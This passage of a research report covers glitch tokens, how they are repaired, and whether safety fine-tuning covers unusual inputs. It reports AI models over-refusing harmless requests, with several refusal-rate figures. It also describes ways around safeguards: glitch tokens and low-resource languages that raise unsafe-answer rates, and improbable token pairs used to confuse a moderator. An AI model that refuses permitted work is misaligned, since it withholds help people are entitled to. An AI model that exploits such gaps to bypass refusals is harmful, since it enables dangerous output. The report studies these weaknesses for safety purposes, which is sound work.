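It tries values of α between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.1 and keeps a new vector only if the model's answers improve. For instance, if *e* is (0.1, 0), *n* is (0.8, 0.4) and α is 0.7, the new vector is (0.59, 0.28). This should work best for a token like "ysics" if its neighbours include related words. An untrained vector may have neighbours unrelated to the token's text, and then the mixture can't give the model information about that text. The edit doesn't slow the model down, but in a model with tied embeddings it also changes how likely the model is to write the token.

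GlitchCleaner, by Fan and colleagues, adds a small trainable branch to the MLPs in the later layers. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices A and B:

W′ = W + λ(α/r)AB.

Here r is the rank and α is a scaling factor, both set to 4. The gate λ is 1 if the input contains a known glitch token and 0 otherwise. In Llama 2 7B, W has 4,096 × 11,008 entries, or about 45 million, while A and B together have only about 60,000. Two such branches in each of ten layers add about 1.2 million weights, or 0.02 percent of the model. The researchers train only these weights, on prompts about the glitch tokens paired with the right answers.

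Fan and colleagues call the method lossless because the gate stays closed for normal inputs, but one glitch token opens it for the entire request. Their results suggest that the gate opens often. Benchmark scores should not change while it is closed, but Gemma 2B's score fell from 11.0 to 9.3 percent on GSM8K and rose from 38.1 to 40.3 percent on MMLU. On average over five models, the changes were small. The repaired Llama 2 generated text about 5 percent more slowly than the original.

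### GlitchPatch and the "rastructure" problem

GlitchPatch leaves the model unchanged and replaces each bad token in its input with several good ones that spell the same text. The simplest way to do this would be to delete the merge that creates the bad token, so that the tokenizer stops one step earlier. Tang and colleagues tried this on all the glitch tokens of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.8-27B, using their test of repeating, spelling and counting.

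In Qwen3.8-27B, "rastructure" is a glitch token, but the tokenizer uses it to build "Infrastructure", which the model handles well. When the merge for "rastructure" is deleted, the tokenizer splits "Infrastructure" into three tokens, and the model fails the test on it. The same thing happened to thousands of other words. In Llama, deleting merges repaired about 8,100 tokens but broke about 10,300, which raised the share of glitch tokens from 17.2 to 18.9 percent. Deleting more merges broke still more normal tokens, and no fixed number of steps back through the merges worked best for both models.

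GlitchPatch therefore keeps all the merges. The tokenizer splits the text as usual, and a program then checks the list of IDs. If it finds the ID of "rastructure", it inserts the replacement. "Infrastructure" has its own ID, so it stays unchanged.

Before this can work, another program has to choose a replacement for each glitch token:

1. It finds all the ways to cover the token's bytes with normal tokens, adding at most eight tokens. These need not be pieces that BPE used to build the token.
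2. It ranks these splits by how often the model fails on their tokens and on neighbouring pairs of them, and keeps the best eight.
3. It tests each of the eight in full prompts. A split must pass three check prompts and then receives a score from twelve others.
4. It confirms the winner with four new prompts. If the model fails any of them, the original token stays.

The score in step 3 is

U = F/12 − 2R/m − 0.02Δ/8,

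where F is the number of failed prompts that the split repairs, m the number that the original token passed, R the number of those that the split breaks, and Δ the number of added tokens. Suppose "rastructure" originally passes four of the twelve prompts, and two splits reach this step (the splits and counts are invented):

| Split | Repairs | Breaks | Added tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
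| "ra" + "structure" | 7 of 8 | 0 of 4 | 1 | 0.583 − 0 − 0.003 = 0.58 |
| "r" + "ast" + "ructure" | 8 of 8 | 1 of 4 | 2 | 0.667 − 0.5 − 0.005 = 0.16 |

The program chooses the first split. The second repairs one more prompt but breaks one that worked before, which the formula penalises heavily.

Testing splits for each glitch token separately fixes many more of them than always undoing the last merge. In Qwen3.8-27B, undoing each glitch token's last merge, while leaving all other tokens unchanged, fixed 42 percent of them. Choosing the best split for each token by testing fixed 87.5 percent, or 73.8 percent when the splits could use only pieces from the token's own merge history.

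If the original token fails all twelve prompts, m is zero and the formula's score is undefined, so GlitchPatch leaves the token unchanged. This affects only about 0.1 percent of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B (roughly thirty), but they may be among the worst.

### Results on ten models

Tang and colleagues ran all four methods on the same ten models and the same lists of glitch tokens. Preparation times are for eight Nvidia A100 chips.

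| Method | What it changes | Glitch tokens fixed | Preparation | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | Values inside the layers | 24.63% | 2.2 hours | 9.2% |
| GlitchEdit | The token's embedding | 58.39% | 4.3 hours | none |
| GlitchCleaner | Adds a branch to later layers | 70.73% | 10.4 hours | 1.0% |
| GlitchPatch | The token IDs in the input | 85.10% | 0.9 hours | under 0.1% |

GlitchPatch had the highest repair rate on every model, from 80.5 percent on Gemma-4-E4B to 91.0 percent on Llama-3.1-70B. It reduced the average share of glitch tokens from 14.88 to 2.27 percent of the vocabulary. It broke no normal tokens because by design it never replaces them. Among 489 benchmark questions in which it replaced a token, five answers changed from wrong to right and two from right to wrong.

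These fix rates somewhat favour GlitchPatch because it selects its splits using the same three kinds of task as the final test, though with different wording. The researchers therefore also tested 2,000 random glitch tokens from each of five models on tasks closer to normal use. The models had to answer questions about something whose name contains the token, copy a sentence exactly, and complete code that uses the token as a name.

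| Task | No repair | GlitchCleaner | GlitchPatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a name | 43.7% | 58.4% | 69.3% |
| Copying a sentence | 39.5% | 53.8% | 65.7% |
| Completing code | 52.6% | 61.3% | 68.3% |
| Average | 45.2% | 57.9% | 67.8% |

The order of the methods is the same, and the gain from 45.2 to 67.8 percent is large. It's harder to tell how much of the remaining third is due to bad tokens, because models also make mistakes with ordinary names and sentences. Running the same tasks with normal tokens for comparison would show how often.

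In Qwen3.8-27B, 1,473 of the 29,451 glitch tokens, or 5 percent, had no alternative split. Most of these are single bytes and other short units. GlitchPatch worked more often on tokens with more possible splits, fixing 85 percent of those with one to three and 99 percent of those with more than fifty.

GlitchPatch also changes only the input, so it can't stop a model from generating a bad token. It would not have kept the Chinese lottery phrases out of OpenAI's answers. The best split depends on the model, so developers have to build a new table after every round of fine-tuning. GlitchPatch is still the most practical of the four repairs for a company that runs its own models, because the company can add or remove a rule without changing the weights.

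### Higher rates in the original papers

Fan and colleagues report that GlitchCleaner repairs 86.88 percent of glitch tokens, but it repaired only 70.73 percent in Tang and colleagues' experiments. GlitchProber's repair rate was originally reported as 50.06 percent and later as 24.63 percent.

Different definitions of a glitch token don't explain the gap. Both original papers count only failures to repeat a token, and when Tang and colleagues recalculated their results for those failures alone, the rates fell slightly, to 68.3 percent for GlitchCleaner and 22.9 percent for GlitchProber. The choice of models doesn't explain GlitchCleaner's higher original figure either, since Fan and colleagues report 95 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and Tang and colleagues report 68 percent for the same model.

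GlitchCleaner's figure is most likely higher because Fan and colleagues trained and tested the branch on the same tokens with the same prompt template. The branch could score well by memorising the answers, without learning to process the tokens in other sentences. Fan and colleagues also excluded tokens that can't be decoded into text, while Tang and colleagues included partial characters, which are probably harder to repair.

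GlitchProber doesn't train on answers, so memorised answers can't explain its higher figure. Zhang and colleagues tested it on five older models and adjusted its constants for each one. Tang and colleagues used newer models and their own settings, which may have suited the method less well. Running the original program on the newer models would help show whether the models or the settings explain the difference.

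The comparison between the two methods in Fan and colleagues' paper is also weaker than it looks, because they applied GlitchProber's published percentages to their own token counts. For Llama 2, Zhang and colleagues had repaired 4,021 of 6,425 tokens, or 62.58 percent. Fan and colleagues list GlitchProber as repairing 2,968 of 4,743, the same percentage.

### What a successful repair implies

GlitchPatch changes no weights, so any information a model gives about a string after the repair must already have been stored in it. The model that described "fortawesome" as a game about building forts already had information about the icon library, presumably learned from text that the tokenizer splits in other ways, such as "fort awesome". In such cases, the model lacked only a usable vector for one token.

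This conclusion doesn't extend to all the repaired tokens. A model can copy or spell a string it has never seen if the pieces are familiar, so success at these tasks shows only that the pieces are well trained. Counting letters may become easier with shorter pieces, even if the original token was thoroughly trained. The questions about names are better evidence, and the share of good answers to them rose by 26 percentage points. But a judging model checked only whether each answer was relevant to the name, and the pieces of a name can be enough for a good guess.

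The byte conversion of Qwen3.8-27B suggests that a model can also retain knowledge it can't use immediately after its text is split in a new way. After the first stage of training, the converted model translated none of 12 English terms into Chinese, although it got 11 or 12 right in each direction into English. After the second stage, it translated all 12 into Chinese. Zhang, Tong and colleagues conclude that the model had kept the knowledge and lost only the link between the concepts and their written Chinese forms. But the second stage included encyclopedia text, so the model may have relearned some of the terms.

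Better tokenization can't give a model knowledge it didn't learn in training. GPT-4-turbo's tokenizer splits the Chinese spam phrases into common tokens, and the model can repeat them all, but it explains fewer of them than of normal phrases.

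## Inputs made of well-trained tokens that training did not cover

A developer can test every token in a vocabulary, as Tang and colleagues did for ten models, but there are too many combinations of tokens to test them all. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰ ordered pairs, which would take just under three hours to check at a million tests per second. It also allows 10⁵⁰ sequences of ten tokens, which would take about 3 × 10³⁶ years at the same speed. A training corpus the size of Beam's contains at most one in 4 × 10³⁶ of these sequences.

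A sentence can be divided into valid tokens in many ways, but the tokenizer produces only one of them. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) reports that, with the vocabulary of Google's Gemma 3, a Tamil sentence can be divided in about 10⁷² ways on average.

Models usually generalize well to sequences they haven't seen, but they can fail even when every token in the input is well trained.

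### Pairs of incomplete characters

Partial-character tokens begin or end in the middle of a character. For example, UTF-8 encodes the Hindi letter ट as the bytes E0 A4 9F and the Chinese character 能 as E8 83 BD. One partial-character token contains E0 A4, which needs another byte to complete a character. Another contains 9F E8 83 BD, which is 能 with an extra byte in front. This token may come from the Chinese word 功能 ("function"), which ends with these four bytes. Together, the two tokens spell ट能, a combination that hardly any real text would contain.

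In *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2024) suspected that models handle such pairs badly because partial-character tokens depend heavily on their neighbours. The bytes E0 A4, for instance, can begin any of 64 characters. The researchers paired tokens whose stray bytes combine into a character, checked that the tokenizer produces each pair from its text, and chose pairs that mix two scripts. Before the restriction to mixed scripts, Llama 3.1's 1,224 partial-character tokens form about 71,000 valid pairs.

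Land and Bartolo had found many under-trained partial-character tokens, which are often fragments left over from building a character byte by byte. To exclude these, Jang and colleagues ranked each vocabulary's tokens with Land and Bartolo's indicators and used only the better-trained half. For each pair, they built a control pair from complete tokens with almost the same ranks.

They tested up to 100 pairs per model with four prompts. In one they asked the model to repeat the text, in two they asked what it meant, and in the other they asked for the output of a short program that prints it. They counted a pair as a failure only if the model never reproduced the text correctly. They then repeated the test with the same text split at character boundaries, so that the model received ट and 能 separately.

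| Model | Improbable pairs | Control pairs | Same text, split between characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 0% | 5% |
| Exaone 3.0 7.8B | 77% | 20% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 33% | 0% | 12% |
| Mistral Nemo | 73% | 1% | 1% |
| Command R | 49% | 8% | 55% |

The control pairs did not have to mix scripts, so their text may be easier to copy. The last column is a better comparison because the text stays the same. The splits there should if anything be harder, since they are longer and the tokenizer never produces them. Yet in Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo they removed at least 90 percent of the failures. These two models can copy the strange text, but not when it is encoded as that particular pair of tokens.

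The result is less clear for Exaone, which still failed on half of the texts, and for Command R, which did slightly worse with the new splits. Since 81 of Command R's 100 pairs mixed Hebrew and Korean, Jang and colleagues tried 38 such pairs in Llama 3.1. The new splits reduced its failures from 32 to 20, so they doubt that the languages explain Command R's result. But Llama 3.1 still failed on 53 percent of the pairs, almost the same as Command R's 55 percent, so text that mixes these languages seems to be hard for both models however it is split.

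Few users will type such pairs by accident, but someone could choose one as a username to confuse an automated moderator. Developers can prevent the problem before training by forbidding merges that cross character boundaries.

### Unusual splits of ordinary text

Unusual sequences of tokens don't always cause failures, even when they make up the whole input. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three instruction-tuned models on ordinary English questions split randomly in ways their tokenizers never produce, such as "lo", "w", "es" and "t" for "lowest". It also tested text split into single characters. The table shows the average share of its normal score that each model kept on 20 benchmarks.

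| Model | Random split | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Qwen2.5 solved 87.3 percent of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K with normal tokens and 78.8 percent with single characters. But the averages make the weakest model, OLMo 2, look better than it is, because over half of the benchmarks are multiple-choice. Its score on a set of easy science questions fell from 85.4 to 36.4 percent, and guessing among four answers would give about 25 percent.

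An unusual split even helps in some tasks. Llama 3.1's tokenizer groups digits from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000" and "0". When Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right, as people do when they write 1,000,000, the model's accuracy in adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5 to 70.2 percent. Splitting text into single characters raised its accuracy in counting letters from 66.5 to 73.5 percent.

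Models may cope with new splits because normal text requires them to learn how tokens are spelled. GPT-2's tokenizer, for example, has a single token for " dictionary" but splits " dictionaries" into " diction" and "aries". To connect the two words, a model has to learn something about the letters in each token. The GlitchPatch repair relies on this tolerance of new splits when it replaces a bad token with several good ones.

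A model can recognise words split into unfamiliar tokens and still fail to answer properly when a request is split that way. Zheng and colleagues gave requests split into single characters to models that had been pretrained but not post-trained. The models wrote barely readable text with words like "Yoou" and "haviin", though some answers were recognisably on topic. Yet the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B could repeat unusually split words 90.8 percent of the time, almost as often as the instruction-tuned version (92.0 percent). Neither version could reliably distinguish an unusual split from a real misspelling. The pretrained model therefore probably treats the request as badly misspelled text and continues in the same style, while the instruction-tuned model has learned to answer fluently however the request is written.

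The researchers tested which part of instruction tuning makes the difference by training several versions of a small Llama model. They measured the share of words in each version's answers that were among the 10,000 most common English words. The share was 79 percent with normal instruction tuning and 7 percent without the markers that separate the request from the answer. It was 18 percent when they kept the markers but replaced each request with the opening of the answer, so that the model learned only to continue a text. To answer properly, the model needed both the markers and examples in which the second part replies to the first.

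### Languages other than English

Ghosh and Jyothi repeated the test in 27 languages with six tasks. With random splits, Llama-3.1-8B lost an average of 23.8 percent of its normal score, about twice its loss in Zheng and colleagues' English tests, though the tasks differed. Qwen3-8B lost 11.4 percent and Gemma-3-12B lost 9.9 percent. Losses tended to be larger in languages whose words the tokenizer normally splits into many pieces, but Ghosh and Jyothi did not separate this from other possible causes, such as how much of each language was in the training data.

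Unusual splits also make the input longer, which could itself cause errors. To check this, the researchers used splits at most 5 percent longer than normal, and many languages still lost accuracy. On a set of science questions, accuracy fell from 78.9 to 71.1 percent in Hungarian but only from 88.0 to 87.9 percent in English.

When the length is nearly the same, the average loss over the 24 languages in this comparison is 2.8 percentage points. The table's normal scores match those of Qwen3-8B, which lost about 6.5 points on the same questions with unrestricted random splits. These figures suggest that more than half of the loss disappears, although Ghosh and Jyothi conclude that most of it remains. This doesn't prove that length causes the difference, because a split of nearly normal length also tends to keep more of the normal tokens.

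The researchers also tried to make Qwen3-8B more robust by fine-tuning it on 1,116 English questions, each in 30 differently split versions. Its average accuracy with random splits rose from 71.8 to 74.8 percent. But training on 30 copies of each question with the normal split raised it to 73.7 percent, so most of the gain came from more practice with the questions. The loss relative to normal splits was 8.5 percent before the training and 8.6 percent after. A small amount of varied training in one language evidently doesn't close this gap.

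### Messages that Claude Opus 5 continued

In the tests of unusual splits, only the pretrained models continued the user's text when they should have answered it. In July 2026, users found simple messages that made a finished assistant, Claude Opus 5, do the same. Posts on X on 27 July, when Anthropic had just released the model, showed its strange responses. For instance, a message containing only three hyphens could lead it to write a short story or a technical specification.

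The most detailed measurements come from an amateur blog. *I sent Claude Opus 5 "- – -"* (Austin's Nerdy Things, 2026) reports 649 calls to the model through Amazon's Bedrock service and another 720 through Anthropic's own developer interface (API). One early test compared short messages sent without a system prompt (the instructions a developer places before a conversation).

| Message | Mean length of the response, in tokens |
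|---|---|
| Two number signs | 1,849 |
| Ten hyphens | 1,399 |
| Three hyphens | 1,326 |
| Three underscores | 666 |
| Three equals signs | 464 |
| Three asterisks | 254 |
| Other marks, such as "..." or ">" | 84 to 223 |
| Two hyphens | 96 |
| One hyphen | 91 |
| "hi" | 34 |

The blog's author attributes the pattern to Markdown, a way of formatting text with punctuation marks. In Markdown, three hyphens draw a dividing line and two number signs begin a heading, while two hyphens have no meaning. This explanation is only partly convincing, because ">" also marks a quotation in Markdown but did not have the effect. The averages are also imprecise, because the test made only 72 calls and responses to the same message varied widely in length. Ten identical calls with three hyphens produced responses of 17 to 4,867 tokens.

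Other tests show more clearly that the model was continuing the user's text. Many blog files begin with three hyphens and a few lines of settings. When the author sent such an opening ending in "post", some responses began with "_id:" or "_title:", completing the user's last word as "post_id" or "post_title". Ordinary prose did not have this effect. In all 12 calls with "The quick brown fo", the model identified the message as cut off.

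The system prompt made the largest difference. On Anthropic's API, three hyphens without a system prompt produced a document in 7 to 10 of 12 calls. With a system prompt saying that Claude was chatting with a user through a messaging interface, the model produced no documents in 24 calls and asked for clarification every time. Even using the lowest count without the prompt, 7 of 12, a difference this large would occur by chance only about once in 10,000 tries. With the shorter prompt "You are a helpful assistant.", the model still produced documents in 9 of 12 calls. Step-by-step reasoning without a system prompt led to documents in 10 of 12 calls, but combining it with the short prompt reduced the number to 1 of 12.

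The blog is weak evidence for finer details. Its author is an anonymous hobbyist who did the work in a day, most conditions had 24 calls or fewer, and Opus 5 ran the tests and drafted the analysis. But the author published the raw responses, had an OpenAI model check the statistics, and reported the ideas that failed. These include one about caching, one about escalation, and two explanations that Opus 5 had offered for its own behaviour. The author also withdrew the idea that text from the serving software was leaking into the responses, since such text could not complete the user's last word. An early finding that maximum reasoning effort fixes the problem rested on four calls per setting, and later tests on Anthropic's API complicated it.

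Independent reports confirm the basic effect. *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (Hruss, 2026) describes a similar response to "see the below" followed by a dash. When asked about the text afterwards, the model insisted that the user had written it. Some readers could reproduce this most of the time. One reader failed in more than 30 attempts on Anthropic's chat website but succeeded through the API.

In *What Claude Saw Below*, Nicholls (2026) collected several hundred responses and found that the trigger mostly stopped working in Opus 5 after 2 August, possibly because Anthropic had patched it. Anthropic had not commented publicly when Nicholls wrote the essay later that month.

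### Why this is not an under-trained token

The failure in Hruss's post has little in common with that of " SolidGoldMagikarp", though *GlitchPatch* (Tang et al.) cites the post as evidence that glitch tokens persist in Claude Opus 5. Dividing lines and heading marks are extremely common in web pages, documentation and code, so their tokens should be among the best trained in the vocabulary. Opus 5 also reads them correctly. It treats three hyphens as part of a document, which they nearly always are in pretraining text.

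The effect of the system prompt is even stronger evidence. A token's input embedding is the same whatever text surrounds it, so if the vector were untrained, one sentence about a messaging interface should not reliably fix the problem. Several unrelated messages also trigger the same behaviour, including the ordinary English phrase "see the below". Nobody outside Anthropic can inspect the model's embeddings, but nothing in the reports suggests they are at fault.

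A gap in post-training is more likely. Most messages in its example conversations ask for something, and probably very few consist of a dividing line with no system prompt. Pretraining data contains many dividing lines followed by more of the same document. If post-training doesn't teach a model what to do with such a message, the model can continue the text as it learned to do in pretraining. This would also explain why a description of the conversation helps, since it makes the input resemble the conversations in post-training.

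The problem could also lie in the software around the model. If that software sometimes left out the marker that ends a user's message, the model would continue the message. The blog's test with the word "post" does not rule this out, because a missing marker would produce the same completions. But the software would have to drop the marker after three hyphens and keep it after "The quick brown fo", on both Amazon's service and Anthropic's. That is possible if the two services share a fault in how they process certain punctuation, but a gap in training requires fewer assumptions.

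Some users feared that the model was showing them other people's messages. Nicholls considers this very unlikely, because the supposed user messages contained phrases typical of Claude and details from Nicholls's own saved memories. In a separate case described on noperator.dev, Anthropic said that similar stray text was not a privacy leak.

A commenter on Hruss's post suggests that the invented conversations may imitate examples from safety training, since many were about mental illness, flattery or attempts to break the model's rules. That would be almost the opposite of a gap, because post-training would have taught the model to write such user messages, and an unfinished input would bring them out. The topics are weak evidence for this, however. People are more likely to share disturbing responses than dull ones, Nicholls's saved memories were largely about AI and delusions, and many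 of the blog's responses were stories about mapmakers.

Anthropic could test the main explanation by fine-tuning a copy of Opus 5 on a few hundred nearly empty messages, each followed by a request for clarification. If the copy then handled triggers not in those examples, a lack of such messages in post-training would be the likely cause. A missing marker would be easier to check, because the company can look at the exact tokens the model received.

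## Whether safety fine-tuning reaches the whole input space

Claude Opus 5 continued some users' dividing lines as if they were documents, probably because few such messages occur in post-training. The blog's author saw no loss of safety behaviour in those responses. But refusals come mainly from post-training too, so a similar gap could leave a model without them. The argument for this worry has five steps:

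1. Safety fine-tuning uses a small sample of the possible inputs.
2. On all other inputs, a refusal depends on the model generalizing from that sample.
3. A model can generalize only to inputs that it represents internally in much the same way as the sample.
4. Some inputs lack such a representation, including those with under-trained tokens.
5. Refusals are therefore not assured on those inputs.

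Steps 1 and 2 hold up well. Step 3 is too strong, and the evidence for step 4 is better for whole languages than for single tokens.

### The size of the sample

Olmo 3's post-training used less than one percent as many tokens as its pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* reports a similar ratio for a second open model, with 37.5 billion tokens in post-training and 8 trillion in the first stage of pretraining. Only part of the post-training data concerns safety. Zhao and colleagues' default fine-tuning mix has 10,000 records, half of them safety prompts. They hold out a tenth for validation, which leaves about 4,500 safety prompts for training.

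If each of these prompts is 50 tokens long, they contain 225,000 tokens in total, too few to include every entry of Qwen3.8-27B's 248,320-token vocabulary even once. Common words would also take up most of the text. Commercial developers probably use much more safety data, but they rarely publish it, so outsiders cannot check which tokens it contains.

In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) found an indirect sign that post-training neglects some tokens. They compared the embeddings of Google's Gemma 3 models before and after instruction tuning. In the smallest model, the vectors of some tokens, often HTML tags and non-Latin symbols, had moved closer together. The cosine similarity of one pair of HTML fragments rose from −0.04 to 0.27. This would be expected if the instruction data hardly contained these tokens, because Gemma uses the same embeddings for input and output,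 and training moves tokens that never come next in a shared direction. The researchers could not check the data, and they doubt that the change does much harm.

Safety fine-tuning can still work on tokens that never appear in the safety data. It adjusts the layers that process every token, and a token that the model learned well in pretraining enters those layers as a useful vector. For example, a model that has learned to refuse help with stealing a car should also refuse when the request names a make of car that the safety data never mentions.

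### Refusals spread beyond the examples

Developers often have the opposite problem, in which refusal generalizes too far. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a model with 8 billion weights, fine-tuned only on harmful prompts, refused 32 to 36 percent of plain harmless prompts and 74 to 84 percent of harmless prompts written to look harmful. Adding an equal number of harmless prompts written to look harmful to the training data lowered these rates to 14 to 17 percent and 30 to 51 percent, so the effect of the added prompts generalized to plain ones. However, the rate of unsafe answers to disguised harmful requests rose from 2 or 3 percent to between 5 and 8 percent.

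This spread may arise because refusal depends on a general feature inside the model. To find this feature, researchers record the vector that a layer computes at the end of each prompt. They average these vectors over many harmful prompts, then subtract the average over many harmless ones. The result is called a refusal direction or a harmfulness direction.

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the refusal direction works across languages. They translated a set of English prompts into 13 other languages and calculated the direction from the English versions. Suppressing it removed most refusals in the other languages as well, and strengthening it brought refusals back. Directions calculated from the German, Chinese and Thai versions had almost the same effect.

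The best reply to the argument as a whole is that if one internal feature controls refusal in many languages, safety fine-tuning doesn't need examples in each of them. The models' ordinary behaviour mostly supports this. Gemma 2 9B complied with less than 8 percent of the harmful requests in 13 of the 14 languages, but with 57 percent in Yoruba, a West African language.

### Languages with little training data

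Yoruba was also the only language in the test with very little training text. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) therefore extended the set to 23 languages and grouped them by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. High-resource languages have a share above 1 percent, and low-resource languages have a share below 0.1 percent.

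| Model | Harmful requests refused, high-resource | Harmful requests refused, low-resource |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 28.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 32.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 70.3% |
| Average | 87.9% | 43.9% |

The models may fail to recognise the low-resource requests as harmful, or they may recognise the harm and still not refuse. To separate these explanations, Aziz and colleagues gave each prompt a harmfulness score

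s(x) = h(x) · v,

where h(x) is the model's internal vector for prompt x and v is the direction calculated from high-resource languages. They then measured how often a harmful prompt scores higher than a harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation 1. Most languages were above 0.85, including many in which the model seldom refused.

However, prompts in low-resource languages scored lower overall. Suppose that in English, harmful prompts score 8 to 12, harmless ones score 0 to 4, and the model refuses any prompt that scores above 6. If harmful prompts in another language score 3 to 5 and harmless ones score −1 to 2, the score still separates the two groups perfectly, but the model refuses none of them. Consistent with this explanation, strengthening the direction restored many refusals, and low-resource languages needed a larger increase.

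The harmful and harmless prompts come from different collections, so the score may partly reflect topic or style. On two other safety tests, the best classifiers built on this signal reached a balanced accuracy of over 90 percent for Gemma and 71 to 77 percent for Llama. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the information is present in both models, but it is much less reliable in Llama.

Wang and colleagues' own measurements don't fit well with their proposal that harmful and harmless prompts form less distinct clusters outside English. In Llama 3.1 8B, the clusters were more distinct in Yoruba than in German (0.32 against 0.22 on a standard measure), yet the model complied with 83 percent of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5 percent in German.

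In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated Wang and colleagues' experiment with three more languages on Qwen2.5-14B. The last column shows the effect of strengthening the English direction.

| Language | Compliance with harmful requests | With the English direction strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| English | 5% | not reported |
| Belarusian | 25% | 1% |
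| Bashkir | 88% | 41% |
| Tajik | 92% | 43% |

Belarusian is closely related to Russian, which may explain why refusal carries over to it much better. The English direction affects all three languages, so each has some connection to the feature that controls refusal, and Ivanova calls this universality graded. Directions calculated from Bashkir or Tajik prompts had almost no useful effect, even on their own language. That result is weaker evidence, because the method discards harmful prompts that the model seems unlikely to refuse, which may leave too few for a good average.

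These results suggest a weaker version of step 3. Representations overlap to varying degrees, and a small overlap can let a model carry information about harm without making it refuse. Because a shared representation doesn't guarantee refusal, the worry is slightly broader than the original argument.

### Newer models in up to 60 languages

All the models in these experiments date from 2024. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested more recent ones on 200 harmful requests in English and on translated variants in up to 60 languages. It counted only answers that gave unsafe help. It also measured how often each model refused harmless requests with the same sentence structure.

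| Model | Unsafe answers, English | Unsafe answers, translated | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 5.3% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |

Olmo 3.1 is the clearest case of refusal that does not carry over from English to other languages. It had no failures on 200 English requests, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5 percent, so chance cannot explain the rise to 13.7 percent. Qwen3.5 shows that a model can refuse reliably in many languages without refusing much else. This may not be generalization, because its developer, Alibaba, may have included most of these languages in the safety training, which outsiders cannot check. The averages may also hide high failure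 rates in a few languages. The judge model was related to gpt-oss, so it may have missed some of that model's mistakes.

Larger models seem to keep their safety behaviour across languages better than smaller ones. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), which studied 12 European languages, found that a Llama model with 70 billion weights did so, while smaller models struggled. *LSR* (2026), a safety benchmark for West African languages, cites an estimate that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduces harmful output by about 45 percent in high-resource languages but only 20 percent in low-resource ones.

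### What a token without meaning can do

An objection to step 4 is that an untrained token has no meaning for the model. If the token replaces the dangerous part of a question, the model has no information about what that part was, so it cannot give a dangerous answer. This is correct for tokens that never occurred in training, but it leaves two possibilities open.

A model can learn what a token means even if the token is missing from the safety data. GPT-4o could explain 44 percent of the Chinese spam phrases in its vocabulary, although it had probably seen them only in pretraining. Such a token can contribute meaning to a request even though the model may never have seen it in an example of refusal.

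Second, a meaningless token might disturb how the model processes a request in the rest of the text. Land and Bartolo warn that under-trained tokens could weaken safeguards by pushing a model beyond what it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues measured unusual attention weights for glitch tokens, which makes such a disturbance plausible.

Glitch tokens appear to have little effect on how models read the ordinary text around them. Tang and colleagues put glitch tokens into 500 sentences for each of three models and asked about the normal words nearby. The models answered 89.4 percent of the questions correctly before repair with GlitchPatch and 89.3 percent after. In a separate test on ten models, the same repair reduced the error in predicting the next 32 tokens by an average of 3.8 percent, so the glitch tokens had a small effect on the text that followed.

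A model can learn to work with tokens it has never seen. Lazić and colleagues trained small models on logic puzzles in which single tokens stood for statements, then replaced some of them with tokens absent from training. Standard models failed, often because they ignored the new token or wrote a familiar one in its place. When the researchers kept all the embeddings fixed at their random starting values, the models could solve puzzles with the new tokens, because the network had learned to treat any distinct vector as a symbol. This is a counterexample to the strict version of step 3, but the models had only 60 to 75 million weights and did only logic, so it doesn't show that chatbots do the same.

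### Unsafe answers with glitch tokens

Tang and colleagues also measured how glitch tokens affect refusal. For each of three models, they built 1,000 harmful requests, each containing a random glitch token from that model's list, and had a GPT-5.6 model judge the answers. Mistral-7B gave unsafe answers to 30.9 percent of the requests, Qwen3.8-27B to 22.1 percent and Llama-3.1-70B to 17.3 percent, an average of 23.4 percent. They then repeated the test with each of the four repair methods. The second column shows how many of the three models' glitch tokens each method fixes on average.

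| Repair | Glitch tokens fixed | Unsafe answers | Reduction in unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 23.4% | |
| GlitchProber | 26% | 21.2% | 9% |
| GlitchCleaner | 73% | 15.6% | 33% |
| GlitchEdit | 60% | 8.8% | 62% |
| GlitchPatch | 87% | 6.1% | 74% |

The study doesn't report how often the models gave unsafe answers to the same requests without glitch tokens. The models may comply with some of these requests anyway, so the study can't establish how many of the unsafe answers the tokens caused.

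GlitchPatch is a partial substitute because it keeps the text the same and changes only the tokens. If it replaced 85 percent of the glitch tokens and the other 15 percent of requests kept their unsafe rate of 23.4 percent, those requests would account for 3.5 of the remaining 6.1 points. The other 2.6 points would come from the requests with replaced tokens, giving them an unsafe rate of about 3 percent. On this estimate, encoding a short string as a glitch token makes unsafe answers several times as likely. The 3 percent figure is very rough, because the judge disagreed with human annotators on 7 percent of a sample.

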